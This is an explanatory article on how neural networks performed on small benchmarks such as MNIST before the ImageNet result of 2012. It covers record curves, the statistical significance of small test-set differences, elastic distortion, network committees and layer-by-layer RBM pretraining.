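# Neural network results on small benchmarks before the deep learning breakthroughs of 2011 and 2012

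## Record curves, neural curves and the question of hidden progress

Artificial neural networks are computer models that learn a task from examples by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights. Researchers have worked on them since the 1940s, with long periods of little outside interest. In the review *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the approach's best-known advocates, recall that by the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had abandoned it and the vision and speech communities ignored it. The groups that continued tested their networks mostly on small datasets of scanned digits, recorded sentences, photographs of toys and film ratings. Neural networks gained wide attention only around 2011 and 2012, when they outperformed other methods by large margins in speech and image recognition.

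The most famous of those wins came in the ImageNet contest, an annual test in which programs name the object in a photograph. A team from the University of Toronto won in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by the contest's organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), gives 28.2% for the winner of 2010, 25.8% for the winner of 2011 and 26.2% for the runner-up of 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by the winning team, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), reports 16.4% for a committee of five trained models, whose predictions were averaged, and 18.2% for a single network. Retellings often credit the 16.4% to one network.

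A gap of that size could mean that neural networks became much better in 2012. It could also mean that they had been improving fairly steadily for twenty years on tests that few outsiders followed, and that ImageNet was the first place where a large audience saw them measured. *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, lends some support to steady progress. It says the winning network had a few novelties but was basically the kind that LeCun and his collaborators had been developing for many years, though LeCun is describing his own work here. Sources also disagree about how hidden the progress was. The 2015 review dates the mainstream's acceptance of these networks to the 2012 contest. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* calls this misleading, because networks of the same type had already won a prominent traffic-sign contest in 2011.

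### Benchmarks and networks

A benchmark is a task with fixed data and a fixed scoring rule, so that different groups can compare their systems. A system learns from a training set of examples with the right answers. It is then scored on a test set of similar examples that were not used in training, and its errors there estimate how well it would do on new cases. Without this separation, a system with enough weights could score perfectly by memorising the answers. This was a real danger for the 2012 network, which had 60 million weights and was trained on about 1.2 million photographs. In the ImageNet contest, each photograph belongs to one of 1,000 categories. A system may name five categories per photograph, and its answer counts as wrong only if the right category is not among them. Since 2011 the organisers have kept the test answers private.

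A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs y₁, y₂, … of the units below it by weights, adds up the products, and passes the total z through a fixed nonlinear function f:

z = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …, output = f(z).

For images, the bottom layer holds pixel values and the top layer gives a score for each category. The layers in between are the hidden layers, and a network that has them is a multi-layer network. The function f must be nonlinear. If it were a straight line, the whole network would be equivalent to one weighted sum, which can only divide its inputs with a flat boundary.

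Training begins with random weights. The network processes an example, and an error function E compares its scores with the right answer. Backpropagation is the procedure that finds, for every weight, how much E would change if that weight changed slightly. It works from the top layer down by the chain rule of calculus. Suppose the procedure already has ∂E/∂zₖ for every unit k in some layer. For a unit j in the layer below, with output yⱼ and a weight wⱼₖ on its connection to k, it computes

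∂E/∂wⱼₖ = yⱼ · ∂E/∂zₖ and ∂E/∂yⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ · ∂E/∂zₖ.

Multiplying the second quantity by the slope of f at zⱼ gives ∂E/∂zⱼ. The same step applies to the layer below, so a single backward pass gives the derivative for every weight. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers E, and the cycle repeats over many small batches of examples. LeCun and colleagues say that several groups discovered the procedure independently in the 1970s and 1980s.

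A convolutional network applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image, since a pattern may appear anywhere in it. Each filter is a patch of weights that responds to a local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Pooling layers then summarise neighbouring responses, so that small shifts in the image matter less. Reusing the filters greatly reduces the number of weights. The first layer of the 2012 network has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of about 35,000 weights. A single unit connected to every input value would need 150,528.

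Researchers often use recurrent networks for sequences such as speech, text and pen strokes. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, defines a recurrent network as one whose connections form loops and a feedforward network as one without loops. At each time step, a recurrent network's hidden units receive the current input and their own previous outputs, so their state depends on earlier inputs. The network uses the same weights at every step. To train it, one can unroll the loop into a feedforward network with one layer per time step and run backpropagation through the unrolled network. This network may be hundreds of layers deep, and Schmidhuber notes that by the late 1980s researchers had found deep networks hard to train with backpropagation.

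### Engineered and learned methods

Most methods that competed with these networks took an older approach. An expert designed a feature extractor, a program that turned raw pixels or sound into a list of informative measurements, and a simple classifier then learned to sort those lists. Here, "engineered method" means a system whose features or structure people designed, with at most a shallow classifier learned on top, and "learned method" means a neural network that learns its own features from data.

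The distinction between them is unclear in several cases. A support vector machine is a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two categories, and it can draw curved boundaries by using a kernel, a fixed formula for how similar two examples are. It learns no layers of features, and LeCun and colleagues argue that generic kernels generalise poorly to cases far from the training examples. On the definitions above it counts as engineered, because a person chose the kernel and only a shallow classifier learns. But if it works on raw pixels, nobody has designed any image features for it, and it can involve less knowledge about images than a convolutional network does. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that convolutional networks make "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images", and they added more human knowledge by training theirs on shifted,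 mirrored and recoloured copies of the photographs. The 2010 ImageNet winner counts as engineered, but it averaged six models that used sparse coding, which usually learns its building blocks from data. Many speech networks took as input coefficients that engineers had designed decades earlier.

A clean comparison of "human design" with "learning" would be hard to draw. Comparing neural networks with all other methods is easier and requires two curves. The record curve plots the best result by any method on a benchmark over time. The neural curve plots the best result by neural networks alone on the same benchmark. The crossover is the point where the neural curve passes the best engineered method. A support vector machine on raw pixels can appear on the record curve but not on the neural curve, however its features are classified.

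A jump is an improvement much larger than the earlier trend of the same curve would predict. Grace (2020), writing for the research project AI Impacts, measures the size of a single improvement by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the 2012 result of the Toronto network, later called AlexNet, at three to six years by this measure, depending on the scale chosen for the errors.

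### A toy crossover

The best result on a benchmark can improve suddenly even if no single method does. For example, suppose an engineered method has a 30% error rate in year one and improves by one percentage point a year, while neural networks start at 40% and eliminate 15% of their remaining errors each year. The record falls by one point a year until year four, when neural networks overtake the engineered method and the record drops from 28% to 24.6%.

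| Year | Engineered | Neural | Record, both measured yearly | Record, network first entered in year five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 29 | 34 | 29 | 29 |
| 3 | 28 | 28.9 | 28 | 28 |
| 4 | 27 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 27 |
| 5 | 26 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 |

If results are measured yearly, the crossover falls between years three and four, and the record drops by 1, 1, 3.4 and 3.7 points in successive years. Someone who watched only the record would notice that the pace had more than tripled, but no single drop is larger than the yearly improvement neural networks were already making.

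This does not depend on the particular numbers. Whichever of the two methods holds the record at the end of a year, the record a year earlier was at least as good as that method's score at the time. The record therefore cannot have improved by more than that method did during the year. If both methods improve smoothly and researchers measure both every year, the record cannot jump.

If nobody enters a neural network until year five, the record drops by 1, 1, 1 and then 6.1 points, even though the networks are exactly as good in every year as before. The relative error reduction, which is the fall in error divided by the old error, is 23% in the last step, after 3 to 4% in each earlier step. If the first entry comes one year later, the drop grows to 8.3 points, because the unmeasured networks improve faster than the record does.

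A real leap could produce the same figures. If neural networks had performed poorly until year four and someone had then invented a far better one, the record would also be 30, 29, 28, 27, 20.9. Those five numbers alone can't distinguish the two histories. Telling them apart requires the neural curve from the years before the entry, and ImageNet had hardly any such curve because, by the organisers' account, large deep networks first appeared in the contest in 2012. The evidence has to come from other benchmarks where people had been testing neural networks all along.

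How a curve looks also depends on how often people measure and which measurements they later print. The table of winners in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists 2010 and 2012 but skips 2011, so it shows one fall of 11.8 points where the annual results show falls of 2.4 and then 9.4. Career incentives have the opposite effect and smooth the curve. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* points out that researchers who want to claim a new record add more points to the curve. This only happens where a method's supporters care about the benchmark.

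### Three sources of a jump

A record can jump because a method was measured late, as in the toy case. If that explains a particular jump, neural curves on older benchmarks should run through the same years without a break, and neural networks should have overtaken other methods earlier on those benchmarks or at least have been visibly closing the gap.

A real leap in the method, by contrast, should appear as a break in the neural curve itself. One candidate from 2012 is Krizhevsky and colleagues' use of rectified linear units, whose function f replaces negative totals with zero. They found that a small test network reached a given training error six times faster with these units than with the traditional S-shaped function, and they add that they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise. Whether this was a leap or one more step in a series depends on how much earlier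 networks had gained from earlier tricks.

A benchmark may also change while keeping the same name. ImageNet's organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, which could have made the task easier. The Toronto team also ran its network on the 2010 test set, for which the organisers had released the answers. Its error rate was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best earlier published result, so the new categories explain little of the jump.

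A larger training set can raise scores without any improvement in method. In ImageNet's separate contest for locating objects, the organisers enlarged the training set between 2013 and 2014. One team's unmodified 2013 system scored 22.6% on the contest's precision measure with the old data and 26.3% with the new, a gain of 3.7 points. The winning score rose by 21.3 points that year, so most of that rise had other causes. More data may also favour one kind of method over another. If neural networks gain more from a million examples than engineered systems do, moving from small benchmarks to a large one would change the ranking even if nobody improved a method. A smooth neural curve on a small benchmark is consistent with that possibility, so it cannot settle the question alone.

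### How much of a difference is chance

Small test sets bring a further problem, because a measured error rate varies with the luck of which examples landed in the test. If a system errs on a fraction p of all cases, and the test set holds n cases drawn independently, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

An interval of two standard errors on either side of the measured error rate covers the true rate about 95% of the time. For the 2012 ImageNet winner, with p = 0.164 and roughly 100,000 test photographs, the formula gives a standard error of 0.12 percentage points. Russakovsky and colleagues instead repeatedly resampled the test photographs and rescored the entry on each sample, which gave a 99.9% interval from 16.04% to 16.80%. The formula's 99.9% interval is nearly the same, from 16.03% to 16.81%, so chance cannot explain the winner's lead of almost ten percentage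 points.

On a test set of 1,000 cases, however, an error rate of 28% has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the engineered method in the toy case, which gains one point a year, could seem to make no progress or get worse. With 10,000 cases and an error rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.1 points, so the difference between a new record of 0.9% and an old one of 1.0% may be due to chance.

Comparisons between two systems are more precise when both take the same test, because only the cases that exactly one of them gets wrong affect the difference in their error rates. If only the old system gets b cases wrong and only the new one gets c wrong, on a test of n cases, the standard error of the difference is close to √(b + c)/n. For example, if the old system makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, the new one makes 80, and they share 60, then b is 40, c is 20, and the difference of 0.20 percentage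 points has a standard error of 0.08. Treating the two results as independent would give 0.13. Published tables rarely include b and c, so readers of old papers usually have to use the less precise estimate that assumes independence.

Both formulas assume that the test cases are independent, but often they aren't. A hundred speech sounds from one speaker, or a hundred photographs of one toy, hold less information than a hundred unrelated ones. The formulas also leave out the variation caused by a network's random starting weights. A record curve keeps only the best of many attempts on the same test, so it will drift down a little even in years when no method improves.

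## MNIST digit recognition, 1998 to 2012

MNIST is a collection of scanned handwritten digits, and the task is to decide which of the ten digits an image shows. Researchers tested both neural networks and competing methods on it from the 1990s onwards, so MNIST, unlike ImageNet, has a series of neural network results for the years before 2012.

The digits came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, which had collected one batch from Census Bureau employees and another from 500 high-school students. NIST intended the employees' digits for training and the students' digits for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges mixed the two batches because the employees' digits were much cleaner and results would have depended heavily on which batch was used for training, as they explain in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*. They put digits by half of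 the students in the training set and digits by the other half in the test set, and added employees' digits to bring each set up to 60,000. A program scaled every digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box and centred it in a 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale image.

The public test set has 10,000 digits, half written by employees and half by students. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) dates the dataset to 1994 and its release to 1998, and suggests that slow computers may explain the smaller test set. It also traces the digits to their writers. The employees' half comes from only 48 people and is so clean that it adds few errors, so most of the errors in the results below are on the other half, about 5,000 digits written by 250 students.

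### The records and their rivals

The table lists the successive records, plus LeNet-5, the best-known early convolutional network. A plain network here has no shared filters, and each unit connects to every unit in the layer below.

| Year | Method | Error rate | Wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | LeNet-5, a convolutional network | 0.8% | 82 |
| 1998 | Boosted LeNet-4, three convolutional networks | 0.7% | about 70 |
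| 2002 | Virtual support vector machine | 0.56% | 56 |
| 2003 | Convolutional network with elastic distortions | 0.4% | 42 |
| 2006 | Convolutional network pretrained without labels | 0.39% | 39 |
| 2010 | Plain network with five hidden layers | 0.35% | 35 |
| 2011 | Committee of seven plain networks | 0.31% | 31 |
| 2011 | Committee of seven convolutional networks | 0.27% | 27 |
| 2012 | Committee of 35 convolutional networks | 0.23% | 23 |

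The years given are publication years, and some results are older. For example, Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, traces the 1.1% error rate of a single LeNet-4 to a 1994 paper.

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) compared many methods on the same digits. LeNet-5 had an error rate of 0.95% when trained on the original 60,000 images. Adding 540,000 randomly shifted, scaled, squeezed or slanted copies lowered this to 0.8%. Boosting, which combines several classifiers and trains the later ones with more emphasis on examples that are difficult for the earlier ones, gave 0.7% with three copies of the smaller LeNet-4. The best support vector machine had an error rate of 0.8%. The paper gives an uncertainty of about 0.1 percentage points for these figures, so neural networks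 and support vector machines performed about equally well in 1998.

In 2002 the record passed to a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on some of the training examples, called support vectors. The system used the virtual support vector method, in which researchers train a machine once, make copies of its support vectors shifted by one or two pixels, and train a second machine on the enlarged set. With 13 shifted versions of each support vector, it had an error rate of 0.56%. A neural network beat this in 2003 with 0.4%, but Keysers also lists a support vector machine from a group at Hitachi, published the same year, that reached 0.42% on preprocessed digits. He counted 42 errors for the neural network too, so the two systems tied. Most accounts suggest a larger lead for the neural network, and the Hitachi result is missing from the better-known list that LeCun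 and colleagues kept on the MNIST web page. Keysers adds that another researcher, Dong, had posted error rates of 0.38% to 0.44% on his own web page by 2005, also with support vector machines, but Keysers could not tell how Dong had obtained them and suspected tuning on the test set.

The 2006 deep belief network, whose layers were trained one at a time on unlabelled digits, became more famous than most of these systems but never held the record.

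### Elastic distortion

Simard, Steinkraus and Platt presented the 2003 network in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003). They recall that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

Their main innovation was a new form of data augmentation, the practice of enlarging a training set with altered copies of its examples. Shifting, scaling and slanting are affine distortions, which keep straight lines straight. People's hands also wobble as they write, and elastic distortion imitates this:

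1. For every pixel, the program draws two random numbers between −1 and 1, one for a horizontal displacement and one for a vertical displacement.
2. It smooths both grids of numbers by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights follow a bell curve of width σ. Neighbouring pixels now move in similar directions.
3. It multiplies the smoothed displacements by a factor α, which sets the strength of the distortion.
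4. For each pixel of the new image, it looks up the grey level at the displaced position in the old image. This position usually falls between pixels, so the program interpolates.

Simard and his co-authors give an example of the last step. In it, the pixel at (0, 0) has a displacement of 1.75 to the right and 0.5 down. The four pixels around the displaced position have grey levels of 3 and 7 in the upper row and 5 and 9 in the lower row. Three quarters of the way along, the upper row gives 3 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 and the lower row gives 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 8. The displaced position is halfway between the rows, so the new grey level is 7.

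If σ is very small, the displacements are noise and the digit breaks up, while a very large σ shifts the whole digit. The best results came from σ = 4 pixels and α = 34, which move a typical pixel by a little over one pixel in each dimension. The program made new distortions for every pass through the training set, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

| Network in the 2003 experiments | No distortion | Affine | Elastic |
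|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 800 hidden units | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Convolutional | not reported | 0.6% | 0.4% |

In both kinds of network, elastic distortion removed about a third of the errors that remained after affine distortion. With affine distortion alone, the convolutional network's error rate of 0.6% was no better than the virtual support vector machine's 0.56%. The convolutional network's lead in 2003 therefore came from the distortions, which people had designed. Keysers reaches a similar view after comparing this network with three engineered systems. He thinks the choice of classifier mattered less than dealing explicitly with variation in handwriting, which all four systems did. He sees only a slight advantage for the neural network, which can train on newly distorted digits at every pass.

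It is unclear whether elastic distortion would have helped a support vector machine as much. LeCun and colleagues' list includes a 2007 hybrid in which a support vector machine classified features that a neural network had learned. Its error rate was 0.56% with elastic distortion and 0.54% with affine distortion.

Deng (2012), in the column *Best of the Web*, reviewed the 68 results on that list and concluded that distortion, convolutional structure and depth all help. To show the effect of distortion, he compared a network with 0.53% error without it to one with 0.35% error with it, but these were different networks from different groups. Ranzato and colleagues provided a cleaner comparison in 2006, when they reported that the same kind of pretrained network had 0.60% error without elastic distortion and 0.39% with it.

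### Five plain networks in 2010

By 2010 most researchers thought that good results on MNIST required something more complicated than a plain network, such as shared filters or pretraining. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether plain networks had failed only because nobody had trained large ones for long enough. They trained five large plain networks with ordinary backpropagation, adjusting the weights after every image. Training on a graphics card was about 40 times faster than on an ordinary processor.

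Before each training pass, the program applied new distortions to all 60,000 images, combining elastic distortion with rotation, slanting and scaling. It rotated 1s and 7s by at most 7.5 degrees and other digits by up to 15, because a tilted 1 can look like a 7. The networks learned only from distorted digits, so the experimenters could use the undistorted training set to find the point in each training run when the network performed best.

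| Units in each hidden layer | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 1500, 1000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 2500, 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| nine layers of 1000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

In the first four rows the error falls as the network grows. If size made no difference, this order would occur by chance one time in 24. The fifth network is the deepest, but it did worse than two shallower ones, so the results are stronger evidence for the benefit of size than of depth. The paper also reports the lowest test error at any point in training, which was 0.32% for the largest network. This can't count as a record because it requires using the test answers to decide when to stop training.

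The new network halved the 0.7% error rate of the plain network of 2003, a much larger gain than the one over the record. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reports error rates between 0.62% and 0.72% for seven networks with a single hidden layer of 800 units, trained on distorted digits. These are about the same as in 2003, so better training of small networks does not explain the gain.

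### Committees, 2011 and 2012

The same 2011 paper combined seven large plain networks into a committee. Six were trained on digits stretched or squeezed to a fixed width between 10 and 20 pixels, and the seventh was the 2010 record holder. Their error rates ranged from 0.35% to 0.52%, and averaging their outputs gave 0.31%.

A committee gains most when its members make different mistakes, as the small networks in the paper show. Seven networks trained on the same undistorted digits, differing mainly in their random starting weights, had error rates of 1.72% to 1.91%. Their committee had an error rate of 1.70%, barely below that of its best member. Seven trained on digits of different widths had error rates of 1.37% to 1.79% individually and 1.31% as a committee. When the training digits were also distorted, the committee's error rate fell to 0.43%.

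Committees of convolutional networks from the same group then lowered the record to 0.27% and 0.23%. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) lists the error rate of each of the 35 networks in the last committee. Their mean error rate is 0.44%, slightly worse than that of the single network of 2003, which made 42 errors (0.42%). Chance in training also mattered a good deal. Five networks with the same design and digit width (20 pixels) had error rates from 0.29% to 0.50%, so a researcher who trained only one could have reported a record or a mediocre result. In 2011 the group did build a single convolutional network that beat the 2003 one, with an error rate of 0.35%, but most of the improvement since 2003 came from averaging the outputs of several networks.

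### How many digits make a record

Cireşan and colleagues call the 35 errors of their 2010 network on 10,000 digits "significantly better" than earlier results of 39 and 40 errors, but they report no significance test. Their error rate of 0.35% has a standard error of 0.059 percentage points, or about six errors. If the results were independent, the difference between 35 and 39 errors would have a standard error of √(35 + 39) = 8.6 errors, more than twice the difference.

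A paired test, which compares the two networks digit by digit, could be more sensitive. The most favourable case for the 2010 network is that it corrected four of the 39 errors and made no new ones. If the two networks were equally good, each of those four digits would be equally likely to favour either network, so the chance of all four favouring the 2010 network would be 1 in 16, or about 6%. This is slightly above the usual 5% threshold for significance, and any new errors would weaken the evidence further. The most favourable case would be significant under the square-root approximation that Yadav and Bottou use, but that approximation is unreliable for so few digits.

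The five records set in 2006, 2010, 2011 and 2012 were 39, 35, 31, 27 and 23 errors. Each step was an improvement of four digits, which is too small to pass the exact test. But the total fall from 42 errors in 2003 to 23 in 2012 was 19 digits, more than twice its standard error, which would be about 8 even if the results were independent.

A paired test is possible for four systems because Keysers obtained the full list of errors for each. The 2003 network misclassified 42 digits and the virtual support vector machine 56, including 20 that both got wrong. The support vector machine alone therefore misclassified 36, and the network alone 22. The difference of 14 digits has a standard error of √(36 + 22) = 7.6, compared with 9.9 if the results are treated as independent. Keysers resampled the test digits many times, as the ImageNet organisers did with their photographs, and estimated a 96%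 probability that the network was the better system. That is reasonable evidence, but the gap is more than three times as large as the one between 39 and 35 errors.

Only eight digits were misclassified by all four systems, so Keysers calculated that a majority vote, with the neural network breaking ties, would have made 35 errors. The result was hypothetical because, for two of the systems, he knew only whether each answer was right or wrong. It still equals the record that the plain network set three years later, and three of the four systems in the vote were engineered methods.

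### The recovered test digits

Small differences are also suspect because hundreds of papers reported results on the same 10,000 test digits, and researchers kept the designs that did well on them. The winning systems could have become good at this test without becoming equally good at reading other digits.

The original test set had 60,000 digits, but MNIST's makers left out 50,000 of them, which were later lost. Yadav and Bottou recovered these digits to check how models performed on data that nobody could have tuned a system on. They rebuilt the lost image-processing program by adjusting their own version until its output matched the known training images almost pixel for pixel, then ran it on the NIST originals. They trained a range of models and tested each on both the published test digits and the recovered ones.

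| Model | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Plain network, 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 variant | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| VGG-11, a convolutional network design from 2014 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Committee of three recent convolutional networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every model did worse on the recovered digits, and Yadav and Bottou conclude that overuse of the test set is a real problem but a much smaller one than many had feared. Part of the gap may instead exist because the official 10,000 digits happened to be slightly easier, which would improve the results of all models, including those that nobody had tuned.

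The order of the models barely changed, and the best one on the official test was also the best on the recovered digits. Paired comparison helps explain why. In Yadav and Bottou's example, one system makes 200 errors and another makes 170, with 40 digits that only the first misreads and 10 that only the second misreads. The conclusion that the second is better would hold even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons on the same test. By contrast, after only 50 experiments, the first system's error rate is uncertain by half a percentage point in either direction.

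MNIST's rankings are therefore more trustworthy than its error rates. This supports the broad order of methods on the record curve, but steps of four test digits are too small to rank methods by. The study did not retest the record systems of 2003 to 2012. If the last committee's error rate of 0.23% rose by a third on new digits, as the recent committee's 0.24% did, it would be about 0.31%.

### Progress close to the limit

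Neural networks held the record in 1998 and from 2003 onwards, and support vector machines were level or close behind until at least 2003. No unnoticed method, therefore, suddenly overtook the field on MNIST late in the period. After 2003, no engineered method on the two lists improved on an error rate of 0.42%, apart from Dong's unexplained figures, while neural networks reached 0.23%.

The pace of improvement in neural networks is harder to judge. Their error rate fell by about 11% a year from 1998 to 2003, by 2% a year from 2003 to 2010, and by 19% a year from 2010 to 2012. The improvement from 2010 to 2012 looks like a large jump because it would have taken about 22 years at the previous period's pace, but it would have taken only about seven at the average pace since 1998. It amounts to a fall from 35 misread digits to 23. The difference is probably real, since a paired test would find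 it significant if the two systems shared just a few errors, but it came from committees of networks, and a committee had already held the record in 1998.

There was also little left to gain. Keysers cites an estimated human error rate of about 0.2%, or 20 of the test digits, and notes that nobody had measured it on the whole test set. His source is a 1993 paper that predates MNIST, so the estimate must rest on other digits. Some MNIST images are ambiguous, and Cireşan and colleagues found that many of their last 23 errors involved broken or strange strokes or wrong labels. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that researchers widely consider MNIST too easy.

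Even a large advance in method would have been hard to see on a test this close to its limit. The 2012 ImageNet winner made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up. The same relative gain over the 2003 digit network would have removed 16 of its 42 errors, a difference of only about two standard errors if the results were independent.

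## Layer-by-layer unsupervised pretraining, 2006 to 2012

Many researchers credit the deep belief network of 2006 with reviving interest in networks with several hidden layers. Its designers first trained the layers one at a time, mostly without labels, which is a form of unsupervised pretraining, and then adjusted them all together. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) stated that all the successful methods for training deep networks relied on unsupervised learning in each layer. In the same year, other researchers showed they could train deep networks without it.

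### Why deep networks were hard to train

As backpropagation works down from the top layer, it multiplies the error signal at each layer by the connection weights and by the slope of the function f. For many years a common choice of f was the logistic sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 1/4. In a chain of single units with weights of 1, five layers therefore shrink the signal to at most (1/4)⁵, or about a thousandth of its size. Weights near the input then barely change, which researchers call the vanishing-gradient problem. *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (Martens, 2010) describes a common result, in which training slows so much that it seems to stop while the network still does poorly even on its training examples.

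Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, calculated how fast the error signal shrinks at the start of training. They assumed independent random weights and an activation function whose slope is 1 near zero, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). If every layer has n units, each unit's error signal is a sum of n random terms, so each layer multiplies the signal's variance by n·Var(w). Researchers commonly drew the starting weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. These weights have variance 1/(3n), so the signal's variance falls to a third at every layer. Over five layers, the typical size of the signal falls by a factor of √243, or about 16.

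This calculation also complicates the usual account, because the outputs of the units shrink on the way up by the same factor as the error signals shrink on the way down. The gradient for a weight is the output of the unit below it times the error signal of the unit above it, so the two effects cancel out, and Glorot and Bengio found weight gradients of roughly equal size in all layers at the start of training. These sizes drifted apart as training went on. In sigmoid networks, the outputs of the top hidden layer also quickly fell to 0, where the curve is almost flat, and this blocked learning in the layers below. A network with four hidden layers slowly recovered, but one with five never did.

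This mainly concerned networks without convolutional layers. LeNet-5, a convolutional network with several layers, was trained with ordinary backpropagation in 1998, so the common claim that nobody could train deep networks before 2006 is wrong for convolutional networks.

### Restricted Boltzmann machines

The building block of the 2006 network is the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). It has a layer of visible units vᵢ, which hold the pixels of an image, and a layer of hidden units hⱼ. Each unit is either 0 or 1, and connections run only between the two layers. Every combination of states has an energy,

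E(v, h) = −Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ are the weights and aᵢ and bⱼ are biases, which make a unit more or less likely to be on regardless of the others. The probability of a combination is e^(−E(v, h)) divided by the sum of this quantity over all combinations, so low energy means high probability.

Switching hⱼ from 0 to 1 lowers the energy by bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ, whatever the other hidden units are doing. It follows that

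p(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ) and p(vᵢ = 1 | h) = σ(aᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ).

A program can therefore draw a whole layer at once if it knows the other layer.

Training should make the training images more probable. For a single image, the log-probability changes with a weight at the rate

∂ log p(v)/∂wᵢⱼ = ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩_data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩_model.

The first term is how often pixel i and hidden unit j are on together when the image is on the visible units. The second is how often they are on together when the machine generates images by itself. To estimate the second term properly, a program has to redraw the two layers in turn until the starting image no longer matters, which can take very long. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton had introduced in 2002, stops much earlier. The one-step version works as follows:

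1. Put a training image v on the visible units and draw the hidden states h.
2. Compute a reconstruction v′ of the image from h.
3. Compute the hidden units' probabilities h′ from v′.
4. Change each weight by ε(vᵢhⱼ − v′ᵢh′ⱼ), where ε is a small learning rate.

For example, take two pixels and one hidden unit, with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, biases of zero and a learning rate of 0.1. In the training image, the first pixel is on and the second is off. The hidden unit comes on with probability σ(0.4) = 0.599, and suppose that it does. The reconstruction then gives the pixels probabilities of σ(0.4) = 0.599 and σ(0.2) = 0.550. Using these as pixel values, the hidden unit's new input is 0.4 × 0.599 + 0.2 × 0.550 = 0.349, and its new probability is σ(0.349) = 0.586. The changes in the two weights are

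0.1 × (1 × 1 − 0.599 × 0.586) = +0.065 and 0.1 × (0 × 1 − 0.550 × 0.586) = −0.032.

The weights are now 0.465 and 0.168. When the hidden unit is on, the first pixel's probability in the reconstruction rises from 0.599 to 0.614 and the second pixel's falls from 0.550 to 0.542. Both move closer to the training image. The one-step change only approximates the true gradient, but Erhan and colleagues note that it very often has the same sign.

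### Stacking and fine-tuning

To build a deep network, a researcher trains one RBM on the images and freezes its weights. The hidden units' responses to the images then serve as training data for a second RBM, whose hidden units supply the data for a third, and so on. The result is a deep belief network. The formula for a hidden unit's probability is the same as the formula for a sigmoid unit's output, so the researcher can copy the weights directly into an ordinary network. The usual procedure became to add an output layer with one unit per category and then train the whole network on labelled examples with backpropagation, a stage called fine-tuning.

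Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, gave a mathematical reason why a second layer should help. For any distribution Q(h | v) over the first layer's hidden states,

log p(v) ≥ Σₕ Q(h | v)[log p(h) + log p(v | h)] − Σₕ Q(h | v) log Q(h | v).

If Q is the distribution the first RBM assigns to its hidden units, the two sides are equal when that RBM finishes training. Its weights are then frozen, so only log p(h) can still change on the right-hand side. The second RBM starts from the same weights. If it then models the hidden states better than the first RBM did, the right-hand side rises, and log p(v) can't fall below its old value.

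The guarantee holds only for exact gradients, so it does not apply to training with contrastive divergence, as Hinton and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only how well the model fits the images, and a model that fits them better does not necessarily classify them better.

### The 2006 result on MNIST

Hinton and colleagues tested their method without building in any knowledge of images. They used no shared filters or distorted copies of the digits, so shuffling the pixels of every digit in the same way would not have changed the result. Their network had two hidden layers of 500 units and a top layer of 2,000, with about 1.7 million weights. They added the labels as extra inputs when they trained the top layer.

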